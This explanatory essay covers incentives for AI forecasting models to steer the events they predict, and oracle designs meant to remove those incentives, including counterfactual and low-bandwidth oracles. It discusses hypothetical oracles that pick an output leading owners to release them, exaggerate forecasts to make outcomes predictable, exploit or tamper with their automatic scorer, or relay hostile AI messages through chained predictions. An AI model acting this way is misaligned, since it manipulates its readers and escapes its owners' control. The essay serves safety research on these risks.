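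On the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Individually, four of the professionals still ranked above every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament that was still under way in August.

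Reinforcement learning on forecast scores explains only part of this. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 without such training. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as a general-purpose model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. Such a system may never have received a reward for a forecast, but its developers can still choose among versions by their live scores, which is the selection pressure described in the previous section.

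### Two gradients at the ticket site

Suppose a ticket site trains such a model on its own published forecasts. After the site announces a forecast of p, the chance of a sell-out is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7). The self-consistent forecast is 0.70, but the forecast with the best expected score is 0.85.

Supervised training treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so on average it follows only the error part of the slope, 1.4(p − 0.7), and stops at 0.70. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that gradient training of this kind settles on self-consistent forecasts under fairly mild conditions.

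A policy gradient doesn't calculate what a different forecast would have scored. The site announces different numbers at different concerts, and the update makes the numbers that earned more reward more likely. An announcement of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.210 and an announcement of 0.80 has one of 0.202, so the forecasts shift upwards. The training data don't show whether 0.80 did better because it was more accurate or because it made the concert more predictable, and the algorithm doesn't need to know. On average it follows the slope of the whole expected penalty,

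1.4(p − 0.7) + 0.3(1 − 2p) = 0.8(p − 0.85),

and heads for 0.85. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning leads to the same place.

Reinforcement learning and supervised training push a model in the same direction when its forecasts have no influence on events. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns probabilities to the possible answers and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that answer. The expected policy gradient is then exactly half the gradient from supervised training on the Brier score.

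This scheme would stop at 0.70 even if the site published every forecast. The model's choice between "sell-out" and "no sell-out" varies at random, but buyers see the probability, which is the same whichever option it picks. The update therefore never compares two announcements that had different effects. Whether a policy-gradient method rewards influence depends on what it compares.

### Four answers to one event

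This matters for the forecasting models described above, because their training usually compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes two answers about one concert, 0.70 and 0.85, and the site publishes 0.85, which changes the real chance to 0.745. The expected penalty is then 0.201 for 0.85 and 0.192 for 0.70. The more predictable outcome lowers both penalties equally, and 0.70 is closer to the real chance. If the site publishes 0.70 instead, the expected penalties are 0.233 for 0.85 and 0.210 for 0.70. The update favours 0.70 in both cases.

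When an answer influences an event, it makes the event easier or harder to predict for every answer to the same question. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this shared effect, much as it removes the advantage of an easy question. If the reaction function is linear, like the ticket site's, the effect cancels exactly on average, and training settles at 0.70.

It is only partial if the program subtracts a learned estimate instead, as in ReMax as Turtel and colleagues describe it. The published answer then gets credit for the predictability it caused, while the unpublished answers pull towards accuracy alone. If the model writes G answers per concert and the site publishes one of them, training heads for

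0.70 + 0.12 ÷ (1.4G − 0.6).

This gives 0.85 for a single answer, 0.724 for four and 0.711 for eight.

| How the site trains its forecaster on live concerts | Where the forecast settles |
|---|---|
| Supervised gradient on each outcome | 0.70 |
| Policy gradient, one published answer per concert | 0.85 |
| Policy gradient, four answers per concert, one published, learned estimate subtracted | 0.724 |
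| Policy gradient, four answers per concert, one published, group average subtracted | 0.70 |

Developers adopted group averages to make training more stable. The protection against steering is a side effect, so they could lose it without noticing. For example, a company that answers each customer's question once and later trains on those answers has only one answer per event. The update then compares rewards across different events, and any reward the model earned by influencing an event counts in full.

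The table also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. As explained earlier, that division would push the ticket site's forecast towards certainty. If the forecast reached 1, the crowd's response would raise the real chance to 0.79, making the exaggeration partly true.

### Questions that are already settled

Almost all of the training described so far uses questions whose outcomes were known before the model answered, such as whether Trump would say "Ukraine" twenty times. The equivalent for the ticket site is training on past concerts whose buyers never saw the model's forecasts. No forecast can change how those concerts sold, so supervised training, policy gradients and selection among models all move forecasts towards the true probability.

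Developers train forecasting models on past events mainly because it is fast. *OpenForecaster* explains that waiting for future events would delay useful feedback by weeks, whereas a language model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so it can be trained to forecast events that have already happened since then. Because this choice has little to do with safety, developers could switch to live training if it became more convenient.

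A company can also reintroduce the influence of forecasts into its training data without training on live answers. If it publishes forecasts for a year and then adds that year's settled questions to its training set, the outcomes reflect how readers acted on the old forecasts. The new model's answers cannot change those outcomes, so training does not push it towards 0.85. But the model learns to match outcomes that its predecessor influenced, and repeated retraining leads to a self-consistent forecast, as it did for the hospital models.

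Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening at eight, their system gives a model about 500 questions due to be settled the next day. The model writes four answers to each question, searching the web at least once per answer. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates a Brier reward for each stored answer and uses the rewards to update the model. It discards about a third of the questions because their outcomes aren't available by then. Over eight days of training, the models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

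FutureWorld resembles the ticket site more than any other system here, because the answer that earns the reward exists before the event. But the answers are stored, and the published method doesn't involve showing them to anyone who could act on them. Even if it did, some questions would be safe, such as one about the highest temperature in Dallas, which a forecast couldn't affect. The project's accompanying benchmark also asks for the price of pigs in China and which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and a widely read forecast could affect either. If a company published one of the four answers to a question, the comparison within each group would remove most of the reward for influence, but nothing would remove it if the company collected only one answer per question and published that.

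Even then the reward would be hard to detect. At the ticket site, telling an average score of 0.70 from one of 0.85 takes about 6,000 concerts for each of the two forecasts. FutureWorld settles roughly 320 questions a day, so collecting that many results would take more than five weeks, even if every question responded to forecasts as strongly as the concert does.

### Rewards over several dates

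Some newer systems forecast the same event repeatedly as news comes in. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to maximise its total score across all its forecasts on a question, and can give it a notebook to carry information from one date to the next. This causes no difficulty on settled questions, because the forecasts can't change the outcome. If forecasts were published while a question was still open, they could affect the outcome, and the model would have a reason to accept a lower first score in order to improve its later ones.

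The ticket site shows how much difference one extra date could make. Suppose it forecasts each concert twice, and that the second forecast comes too late to affect sales. Let the first forecast be 0.7 + d. The expected penalty for the first is 0.21 − 0.12d + 0.4d², as before. The second can simply report the new chance of a sell-out, which leaves only the event's own uncertainty, 0.21 − 0.12d − 0.09d². Together they come to

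0.42 − 0.24d + 0.31d².

This keeps falling until d is about 0.39, but d cannot exceed 0.3 because a probability cannot exceed 1. The best opening forecast is therefore 1. The site had an incentive to say 0.85 when there was one date, but with two it has an incentive to first forecast that a sell-out is certain and then correct the forecast to 0.79. A developer could avoid this by rewarding each forecast only for its own score, but training would then no longer reward early research for its usefulness later.

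A forecaster can also be rewarded for matching the market price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares rewards based on outcomes with rewards based on markets and describes the choice as a tradeoff between variance and bias. An outcome is a single noisy 1 or 0, while a price arrives sooner and varies less but can be wrong. If people read the forecasts, a price is also much easier to influence than an election, because a forecaster rewarded for agreeing with tomorrow's price needs to persuade only the traders.

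### What past data leave open

Training a model only on settled questions doesn't ensure that it will ignore its influence on events once people start to read its answers. The model might have learned any rule that produces good forecasts when forecasts can't affect the outcome, and these rules produce different forecasts once the outcome depends on what the model says.

The differences are easy to see in the first version of the ticket site, which had a more excitable crowd. The chance of a sell-out was 0.5 without a forecast, and the reaction function was f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p. Suppose the site trains four models on old concerts for which nobody saw a forecast. All four learn to answer 0.50 and get identical scores. The site then publishes their answers.

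| Rule the model learned | Published forecast | Real chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict sales as if nobody forecast them | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.250 |
| Predict sales as if a simple forecaster had announced 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.668 | 0.224 |
| State the probability that will hold once people have read it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Get the best expected score | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.180 |

Accuracy on past data rules out many bad forecasters, including one that always claims to be certain, but it cannot distinguish between these four, however many old concerts the site collects.

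*Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines what an oracle might learn from supervised training on historical data. Its concerns also apply to policy-gradient training on settled questions, since both methods reward the same forecasts on those questions. The paper presents consequence-blindness as the most desirable property for an oracle. A consequence-blind oracle ignores every connection between its answer and the world it is predicting, so it doesn't choose answers for their effects. The paper also examines how consequence-blindness relates to several other properties an oracle might learn.

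A *factual* oracle predicts the real world, including the effects of its answer, while a *counterfactual* oracle predicts a world in which its answer has no such effects. The first rule in the table is counterfactual and the last two are factual. Predicting an imaginary world isn't enough to make an oracle safe, though. The essay compares such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who knows the fight is fictional but may choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world without forecasts in whatever way best serves some purpose in the real world, and nobody could check the description against events.

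A factual oracle can be consequence-blind if its model of the world doesn't identify it as the source of its own answers. The model may include the fact that the ticket site publishes some system's forecasts, but not that the oracle is that system. To predict sales, the oracle then has to predict what that system will announce, and that system has to do the same. If this reasoning continues far enough, it reaches 0.70. When several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank run, it could reach any of them, though not because of any preference for it. The second rule in the table avoids the regress by replacing the oracle with a simple fixed forecaster. This gives a unique but somewhat wrong answer.

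An oracle may also be *myopic*, meaning that it aims only to answer the current question accurately. A non-myopic oracle might instead learn to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, or to minimise its total error. Both rules can fit the training data perfectly, but after deployment the first favours getting as many easy questions as possible, and the second favours getting people to stop asking. Under either rule, the oracle might give a worse answer now to influence what people ask later. A myopic oracle doesn't do this, but it can still choose a self-fulfilling answer.

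Myopia can also fail because of how an oracle reasons about copies of itself. An oracle that reasons *causally* considers only the effects of its answer. One that reasons *acausally* also considers what its answer implies about the answers of similar systems, including its past and future versions. Even if it cares only about its current score, such an oracle might give up some accuracy on one question to make later ones easier, on the grounds that earlier versions, reasoning in the same way, will have done the same for it. It would reach this cooperation by reasoning, without any training that rewarded it, whereas the learners in the previous section came to cooperate with their future selves in a prisoner's dilemma through selection.

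The essay also distinguishes between an oracle that aims to give the best forecast it can at the time and one that aims for its forecast to turn out right. The two aims differ little while the oracle can only answer questions. If it later gets a chance to act before the event, the second aim gives it a reason to make its earlier forecast come true, so the distinction matters more as forecasters become agents with tools. A model trained to search the web for evidence already takes actions, though reading web pages rarely affects the events it forecasts.

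### Which rule is likely?

The main argument for optimism is that honest forecasting is simpler than maximising the score. Both require estimating the probabilities, but a score-maximiser must also work out which report would score best. On past data this extra step never changes the answer, so training does not reward learning it. According to the essay, this is some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest forecaster is still far from consequence-blind, because it takes its own influence into account when it finds that a forecast of 0.70 will still be accurate once it is given and a forecast of 0.50 won't.

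The argument is weaker for language models than for a predictor trained from scratch. Before its forecasting training begins, a language model has already been trained on text about scoring rules, bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, so it doesn't have to learn the extra step from nothing. It may also have learned from its training text how forecasts affect people, even though none of its own forecasts ever affected anyone. We can't tell from the training data whether it would use that knowledge to improve its score.

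There is a similar disagreement over myopia. A commenter on the essay objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, and asked why anyone should spend so much time on the alternatives. A co-author replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it and there was no way to guarantee or test for it. Both can be right, because if earlier answers never affected later questions in training, training would not reward looking ahead, but would penalise it only if it made the current answer worse.

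*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses more doubt that developers could choose the rule they want. It describes consequence-blindness as the ideal but "somewhat nebulous", and says it is unclear whether realistic training would favour it. It considers training a model to reason by a "lonely" causal decision theory, which would ignore both the model's connection to similar systems and its effect on other agents' behaviour. But controlling which decision theory a model learns seems extremely difficult, and decision theory may not be the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

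Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle safest if it predicts only things it cannot influence. Where influence is unavoidable, they prefer an oracle that treats the outcome as fixed while improving its forecast. Such an oracle answers honestly and doesn't choose among self-consistent forecasts to improve its score, though it may still give a harmful one.

### Evidence from forecasters in use

People already pay for AI forecasts and trade on them. Alexander describes buying a forecast from the company FutureSearch for $8, and reports one founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Another founder told Alexander that their system was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Such profits suggest that the forecasts are good enough to act on, but not that a forecast changed what it predicted, since a trader gains most by keeping a good forecast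 private.

Harford worries more broadly that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy about the world's most powerful companies controlling accurate forecasting systems. That is a reasonable concern about the owners, but it isn't evidence about the models. No one seems to have measured a reaction function for published AI forecasts of news events, which would show how much an election or a share price moves when the forecast rises by ten points. There also seems to be no published test of whether a model trained on forecast scores exploits any influence it has.

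Such a test would need a setting where researchers know the reaction function, because even an honest forecaster changes its answer when it learns that people will read it. At the ticket site with excitable buyers, an honest forecast would move from 0.50 to 0.70 after publication, not to 1.00. Researchers could describe the buyers' behaviour to a trained model, tell it in some trials that its answer would stay hidden and in others that buyers would see it, and compare its forecasts with these numbers.

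*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that may already provide a more realistic setting. The project uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. The institute wants to measure how well AI systems forecast the effects of such changes. If the change were a forecast shown to the players, researchers could use the same method to measure how the forecast affected the game.

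The project exists because AI systems have been weaker at questions about effects. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some event occurred. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that current systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions and would improve gradually. A model that deliberately steered events would need this skill to predict the effects of each answer it could give. Forecasting companies are already working on it for customers who want to know what a policy would do.

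## Oracles whose scored answers are hidden or drawn from a short list

When a forecaster trains on settled questions, it has nothing to gain from trying to influence events, because they have already happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs meant to give similar protection on questions about the future, where people read the answers in time to act on them. A *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. A *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe.

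In their worst-case model, the oracle receives a question and picks one of several outputs. Most end the episode with an ordinary reward, but one, called e, leads the people outside to release the oracle, which earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will always pick e. The model assumes that such an output exists and that the oracle knows it, without specifying what e would look like or how an oracle would find it. A design that works under these assumptions should also work for a weaker oracle or more careful readers.

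### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The owners could remove the oracle's incentive to pick e by always shutting it down, without a reward, before they read its answer, but then accurate answers would also go unrewarded. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with an occasional hidden test.

1. The owners ask about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
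2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place. Its probability is small.
3. Without an erasure, the owners shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known and pays the oracle a score S(F, o).

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

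where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The answer can't change the probability, because the random device takes no account of it. It can't change F in an erasure either, because nobody has read it. The oracle is thus forecasting something it cannot influence, and in that case a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

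Output e also no longer raises the oracle's reward. If people read it, the oracle's episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if it is erased, nobody sees it and can be persuaded by it.

At the ticket site with excitable buyers, a concert has a 0.5 chance of selling out if nobody sees a forecast and a 0.42 + 0.4p chance if the site announces a forecast of p. When the site published and scored every forecast, the best-scoring report was 1.00. If it scores only hidden forecasts, the expected penalty is (p − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is lowest at the honest forecast of 0.50. A report of 1.00 has an expected penalty of 0.50, twice the honest forecast's 0.25. As with settled questions, every training method discussed so far leads to the honest forecast.

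The same reward can cover several questions by adding up their scores. It can also get the oracle to name the most likely of several outcomes, along with its probability. Suppose the oracle names an outcome and gives it probability o. It scores 2o − o² if that outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. An honest report of an outcome with probability q has an expected score of q². With three outcomes at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle does best by naming the first.

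Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this as a form of supervised training that continues while people use the system. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the training cases are selected at random after the oracle answers, and the oracle can't predict the selection, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the ones people rely on. Training on old records doesn't guarantee this, since the world may have changed since people collected them. The guarantee covers how the oracle behaves when it answers, but not what happens after people read the answer, when the two kinds of case differ.

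### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this difference with a small experiment in which company number i earns a profit of 26 − i if nobody reads the forecast, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If the public reads the forecast, the company earns 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. The oracle was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It received the company's number, predicted the profit and learned only from erasures.

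Company 20 would earn 6 if left alone. A forecast of 6 is correct if it is erased, but if the public reads it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

| Forecast the public reads | Profit that follows | Profit minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

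During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Under the experiment's rule, a network that has learned perfectly will underestimate every published profit by 30 per cent of what the company would have earned anyway. This error is 1.8 for company 20 and 7.5 for company 1, the most profitable.

The experiment shows which question the network learns to answer. It does not test whether erasure restrains an oracle that would otherwise manipulate people, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The network had no information about its readers, and profits followed exactly from forecasts, so there was no uncertainty to reduce by steering. Even an oracle that maximised its score on published forecasts would have announced 10.5 for company 20, since that forecast has no error.

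### The price of hidden answers

In the proof, the probability of an erasure multiplies every answer's expected reward equally, so a perfect reward-maximiser would give the same answer whether erasures happened one time in ten or one in a million, but a system that has to learn from its scores needs erasures much more often.

If the owners erase 1 answer in 100, they need 100 questions for each training example. The forecasting model that Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 settled questions would have needed a million live ones. At FutureWorld's rate of roughly 320 settled questions a day, that would take more than eight years. The ticket site would need 10,000 concerts to get 100 hidden forecasts, which is enough to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of five percentage points. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this training expensive and slow, and notes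 that it gives up opportunities to learn. Developers could use fewer live questions by training first on old records and using erasures only to keep the model up to date.

They should also leave the published answers out of the training data. Those answers score zero in the paper's formula, but when the score is the negative of the squared error, zero is a perfect score. An algorithm that learned from them would reward whatever the oracle said. Because erasures are random, the effect averages out in the long run, but with 99 such rewards for every real one, it would add a lot of noise.

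Each erasure also deprives someone of an answer. Medical researchers have studied this drawback while looking for ways to avoid retraining risk scores on patients whose treatment those scores influenced. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set, and retraining only on them. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can make less likely by prescribing aspirin. Women in the holdout set would get the usual care without a score, so doctors would be less reliable at prescribing aspirin to those who need it.

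The size of the holdout set involves a trade-off. If N is the total number of patients and n the number held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n training examples. The second cost falls as n grows. To take invented figures, let k₁ be 1 and k₂(n) be 100/n. The best holdout set for a million patients is then 10,000 people, or 1 in 100. For 10,000 patients it is 1,000 people, or 1 in 10. A service with many users can therefore hide a much smaller share of its answers than one with few.

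Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a more general result for risks that drift over time. With a well-chosen holdout set and frequent enough updates, the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. At that rate, eight times as many patients means four times the harm. If developers never update the score, or update it on patients whose care it influenced, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the harm from a bad score is proportional to its squared error and that the harm from leaving a patient without a score is finite. The researchers acknowledge that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, developers must settle for a worse model.

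The average doesn't show who is made worse off. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the patients. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but it withholds something useful from people who never agreed to it. Choosing whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor treat all patients alike but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may work worse for groups that seldom volunteer. An oracle's owners would face the same choice whenever an answer mattered to the person who asked.

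### A short list of approved answers

The low-bandwidth oracle avoids these drawbacks because people always read its answer. To keep it safe, the owners draw up a list of outputs that they are confident won't lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. The most restrictive list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the owners could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that, though the paper gives no method for estimating this.

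A coarse list can exclude a harmful answer that nobody has identified. Suppose a forecast of exactly 0.613 would trigger a fault in the software that records the scores. An oracle that must choose from a list of tenths can't give that forecast, although it could if the list were in thousandths.

A short list limits the ways an oracle can influence readers but, unlike erasure, doesn't remove the reward for doing so. If the ticket site allows only forecasts of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and still scores the ones it publishes, the expected penalties are 0.42, 0.32, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. The oracle still announces that a sell-out is certain, since that forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

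Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions as well. The safest are those whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer. The next safest are those they call "top answer preserving", where the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still the best when it can announce any answer on the list. Suppose the owners ask which of two concerts will sell out and reward the oracle if the one it names does. If the oracle says nothing, concert A has a 60 per cent chance and concert B a 50 per cent chance. If being named raises A to 65 per cent and B to 60 per cent, the oracle still names A, so the question is top answer preserving. But if being named raises B to 75 per cent, the oracle names B and partly decides the outcome it was supposed to predict. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

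To check that a question keeps its top answer, the owners would need to know the reaction function, which describes how people respond to each answer on the list. They usually don't know it, although it is easier to learn for two answers than for every number between 0 and 1.

The design must also confine rewards to one episode, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous one. Two oracles can create the same danger. Suppose the owners trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They have vetted each oracle's 32 messages, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations the two halves can form. If one combination would lead to the release of both oracles, each has a reason to supply its half.

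Asking two oracles for half a message each becomes safe if the owners can check and reward the first half, and shut down the first oracle, before they ask the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the second will say. If the owners can only judge the two halves together, both rewards depend on the combined message, and restricting answers to a short list no longer protects the owners.

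### A forecast for a world in which nobody reads it

The most basic objection to the counterfactual oracle is that its answer stops applying once someone reads it. Heitzig rejects counterfactual questions for this reason. The ticket site's forecast of 0.50, for example, is twelve percentage points too low as soon as buyers see it.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the question. A promoter deciding whether to add a second date could keep the forecast private, and 0.50 would then be about right. A doctor often needs to know the risk in a world without the forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent treated, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the forecast is higher. A self-consistent forecast might be 30 per cent, which would lead to milder treatment and so come true. The forecast would be accurate,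 but the patient would get less treatment than an untreated risk of 50 per cent calls for.

Oracles scored for accuracy are usually penalized when a warning prevents the harm it predicts. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because it is scored only on occasions when nobody received its warning. But people have to go without a warning on those occasions, and if the harm then occurs, it becomes training data.

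*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI to assume that its output will have no effect on reality, without actually erasing any answers, so no answers are lost. But the paper notes that if this assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the probability of an answer given the assumption is undefined, and any answer could pass as correct. Erasing answers at random avoids this problem because the assumed situation does sometimes occur. As a precaution, the paper proposes having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm, without letting that copy change the answer.

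Even with erasures, the situation in which the answer is hidden may not be quite the one people have in mind. Ticket buyers who are used to seeing a forecast may read something into a blank space. The oracle would correctly predict their reaction to the blank, which could differ from how they would behave if the site had never published forecasts.

### How influence leaks back

The proof requires that an erased answer has no effect on the outcome. The owners can easily break this condition by accident, most simply by asking another oracle the same question when they still want a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle can anticipate it and will then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

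Suppose the ticket site responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle once, and that the second answer also has a 1 in 100 chance of erasure. No further query follows, so the second oracle answers 0.50. If the site publishes this, the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.62. The first oracle is forecasting what happens after its own erasure, so its best answer is 0.99 × 0.62 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 0.619. If the site instead keeps asking until an answer gets through, every erased concert eventually gets a published forecast. The best answer is then the self-consistent 0.70, the same as without erasure.

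A ban on repeating the question is hard to enforce, because people can rephrase it. A customer who can't learn the chance of a sell-out can ask how many tickets will be left on the day. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats this as one case of a wider problem in which answers to related questions carry information about the answer that is supposed to stay hidden. Hospitals could have the same problem with holdout sets, because doctors who have used a risk score for years may learn how it behaves and mentally apply it to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that, where it is ethical, one group of doctors could treat only patients with scores and another only patients without them.

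Other people's oracles can influence the outcome an oracle is predicting, even if every owner follows the rules. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people can still read the other company's answer.

The ticket site shows how far this can shift a forecast. Suppose two sites cover the same concerts with identical oracles and each hides 1 forecast in 100 at random, independently of the other. When one hides its forecast, buyers nearly always see the other's. If both oracles answer p, the best answer satisfies

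p = 0.99 × (0.42 + 0.4p) + 0.01 × 0.50,

which gives about 0.697. The two oracles end up almost exactly at the self-consistent forecast of 0.70, although each is answering a question about a world without its own forecast. In the bank-run example, two such newspapers could settle near any of the three self-consistent forecasts.

This is still better than rewarding a single oracle for published forecasts, which led to an announcement of 1.00. Neither oracle can raise its score by exaggerating, because its answer is hidden whenever its score counts. That holds if each treats the other's answer as fixed. If they reason acausally, each will take its own answer as evidence of what the other will answer. An answer of 1.00 then implies that the other site is announcing 1.00 too. This makes the sell-out more predictable, so the incentive to exaggerate returns.

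Both sites could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that buyers see either both forecasts or neither. The best answer for each would again be 0.50. This is simple within one company, but competitors would have to agree to withhold both forecasts from the public at the same time. Waiting for independent erasures to coincide isn't practical, since that would happen only once in 10,000 concerts.

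The problem is worst when an oracle helps to produce the outcome that decides its own score. One proposal was to ask the oracle a hard question, let a person work out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and score the oracle by how closely it had predicted the person's answer. But the oracle's answers to the smaller questions influence the person. Someone in the discussion pointed out an extreme case, in which every answer is a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that same argument, and the prediction is perfect. Rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers are hidden too would prevent this. With two smaller questions and a 1 in 100 chance of hiding each answer, all three answers would be hidden once in a million attempts, and the person would then have to do all the work unaided.

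### Messages from a hostile system

That proposal was an entry in a 2019 competition, announced in *Contest*, that Stuart Armstrong ran to find good questions for the two designs. Another entry, which exposed a stranger difficulty, suggested that if the oracle stays silent, the owners commit to observing events for a week and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message, so whenever there is no erasure, the owners can read a prediction of next week's advice today.

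Suppose that a hostile AI takes control during that week and writes the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict the hostile text, and the owners would read it before any takeover had happened. The text could persuade them to build the hostile system sooner, even if the oracle has no bad motive and is only predicting correctly. If the chance of a takeover during the week is 1 per cent, an oracle that picks messages in proportion to their probability will output a hostile one about 1 time in 100.

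Several oracles can carry such a message over a longer period. Next week's message may quote a prediction of the following week's message, which may quote another, so text from a system that first appears ten weeks from now could reach us today in ten steps. Armstrong gave the entrant $150 for finding this "bucket chain".

The scenario requires a hostile system to arise within the period covered by the predictions and to make an effort for the sake of a world other than its own, since nobody in its own world read the oracle's answer. Not every system would do that. One suggested precaution is for the owners of an oracle that looks N days ahead to stop using such oracles for N days after an erasure. The predicted message then can't quote further predictions, so the chain can't form. The oracle could still pick up text from a hostile system that arises within those N days, so shorter periods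 are safer.

A milder version of the problem can occur without a takeover. Dai's entry proposed asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on a forum about AI safety. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate readers, and Dai suggested predicting posts on a private forum instead.

The risk depends greatly on the length of the answer. If a hostile system had a 1 per cent chance of controlling whether a concert sells out, it could move the honest forecast from 0.50 to at most 0.505. A page of text leaves far more room for harm. Owners who worry about this could both hide the scored answers and restrict every answer to a short list.

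### Trusting the scorer

In an erasure, no person can check the score, because checking would mean reading the answer. Scoring therefore depends entirely on an automatic system that obtains the actual outcome and compares it with the oracle's answer. For ticket sales, the system needs a reliable record and one subtraction. For a predicted forum post, it has to determine whether two texts are similar, and Dai acknowledged that an oracle might produce text that exploits weaknesses in the model making the comparison.

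Dai's essay originally said that an oracle couldn't cheat if the system stored its answer securely and computed a simple distance between that answer and the outcome. Alex Turner replied that the scorer is still a physical machine in the oracle's world, so the design relies on a box that a very capable system would be looking for ways to break. Another commenter answered that gradient descent doesn't train a model to look for such ways if cheating never happens in training. Dai later saw a harder problem, which is that a model trying to reduce the real distance behaves just like one trying to reduce the recorded distance until one of them finds a way to cheat. Even the first model might try to change the event to match its answer if it got the chance. The owners would need a model that ignores any influence it has over the outcome, which is close to the consequence-blindness discussed in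 the previous section and no easier to guarantee.

The proof doesn't address this, since it shows which answer would earn the most reward, not what a trained system will aim for. It also assumes that the oracle cares only about its current episode, and erasure doesn't make that assumption true.

Some answers may also never be scored. An answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, has no score unless someone tests the treatment after an erasure. An oracle that forecasts disasters gains nothing by predicting one that would destroy the scoring system, so its failure to predict such a disaster would not be reassuring.

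### What people found to ask

Armstrong's competition offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai won this prize for suggesting that the oracle predict forum posts, and for several similar ideas.

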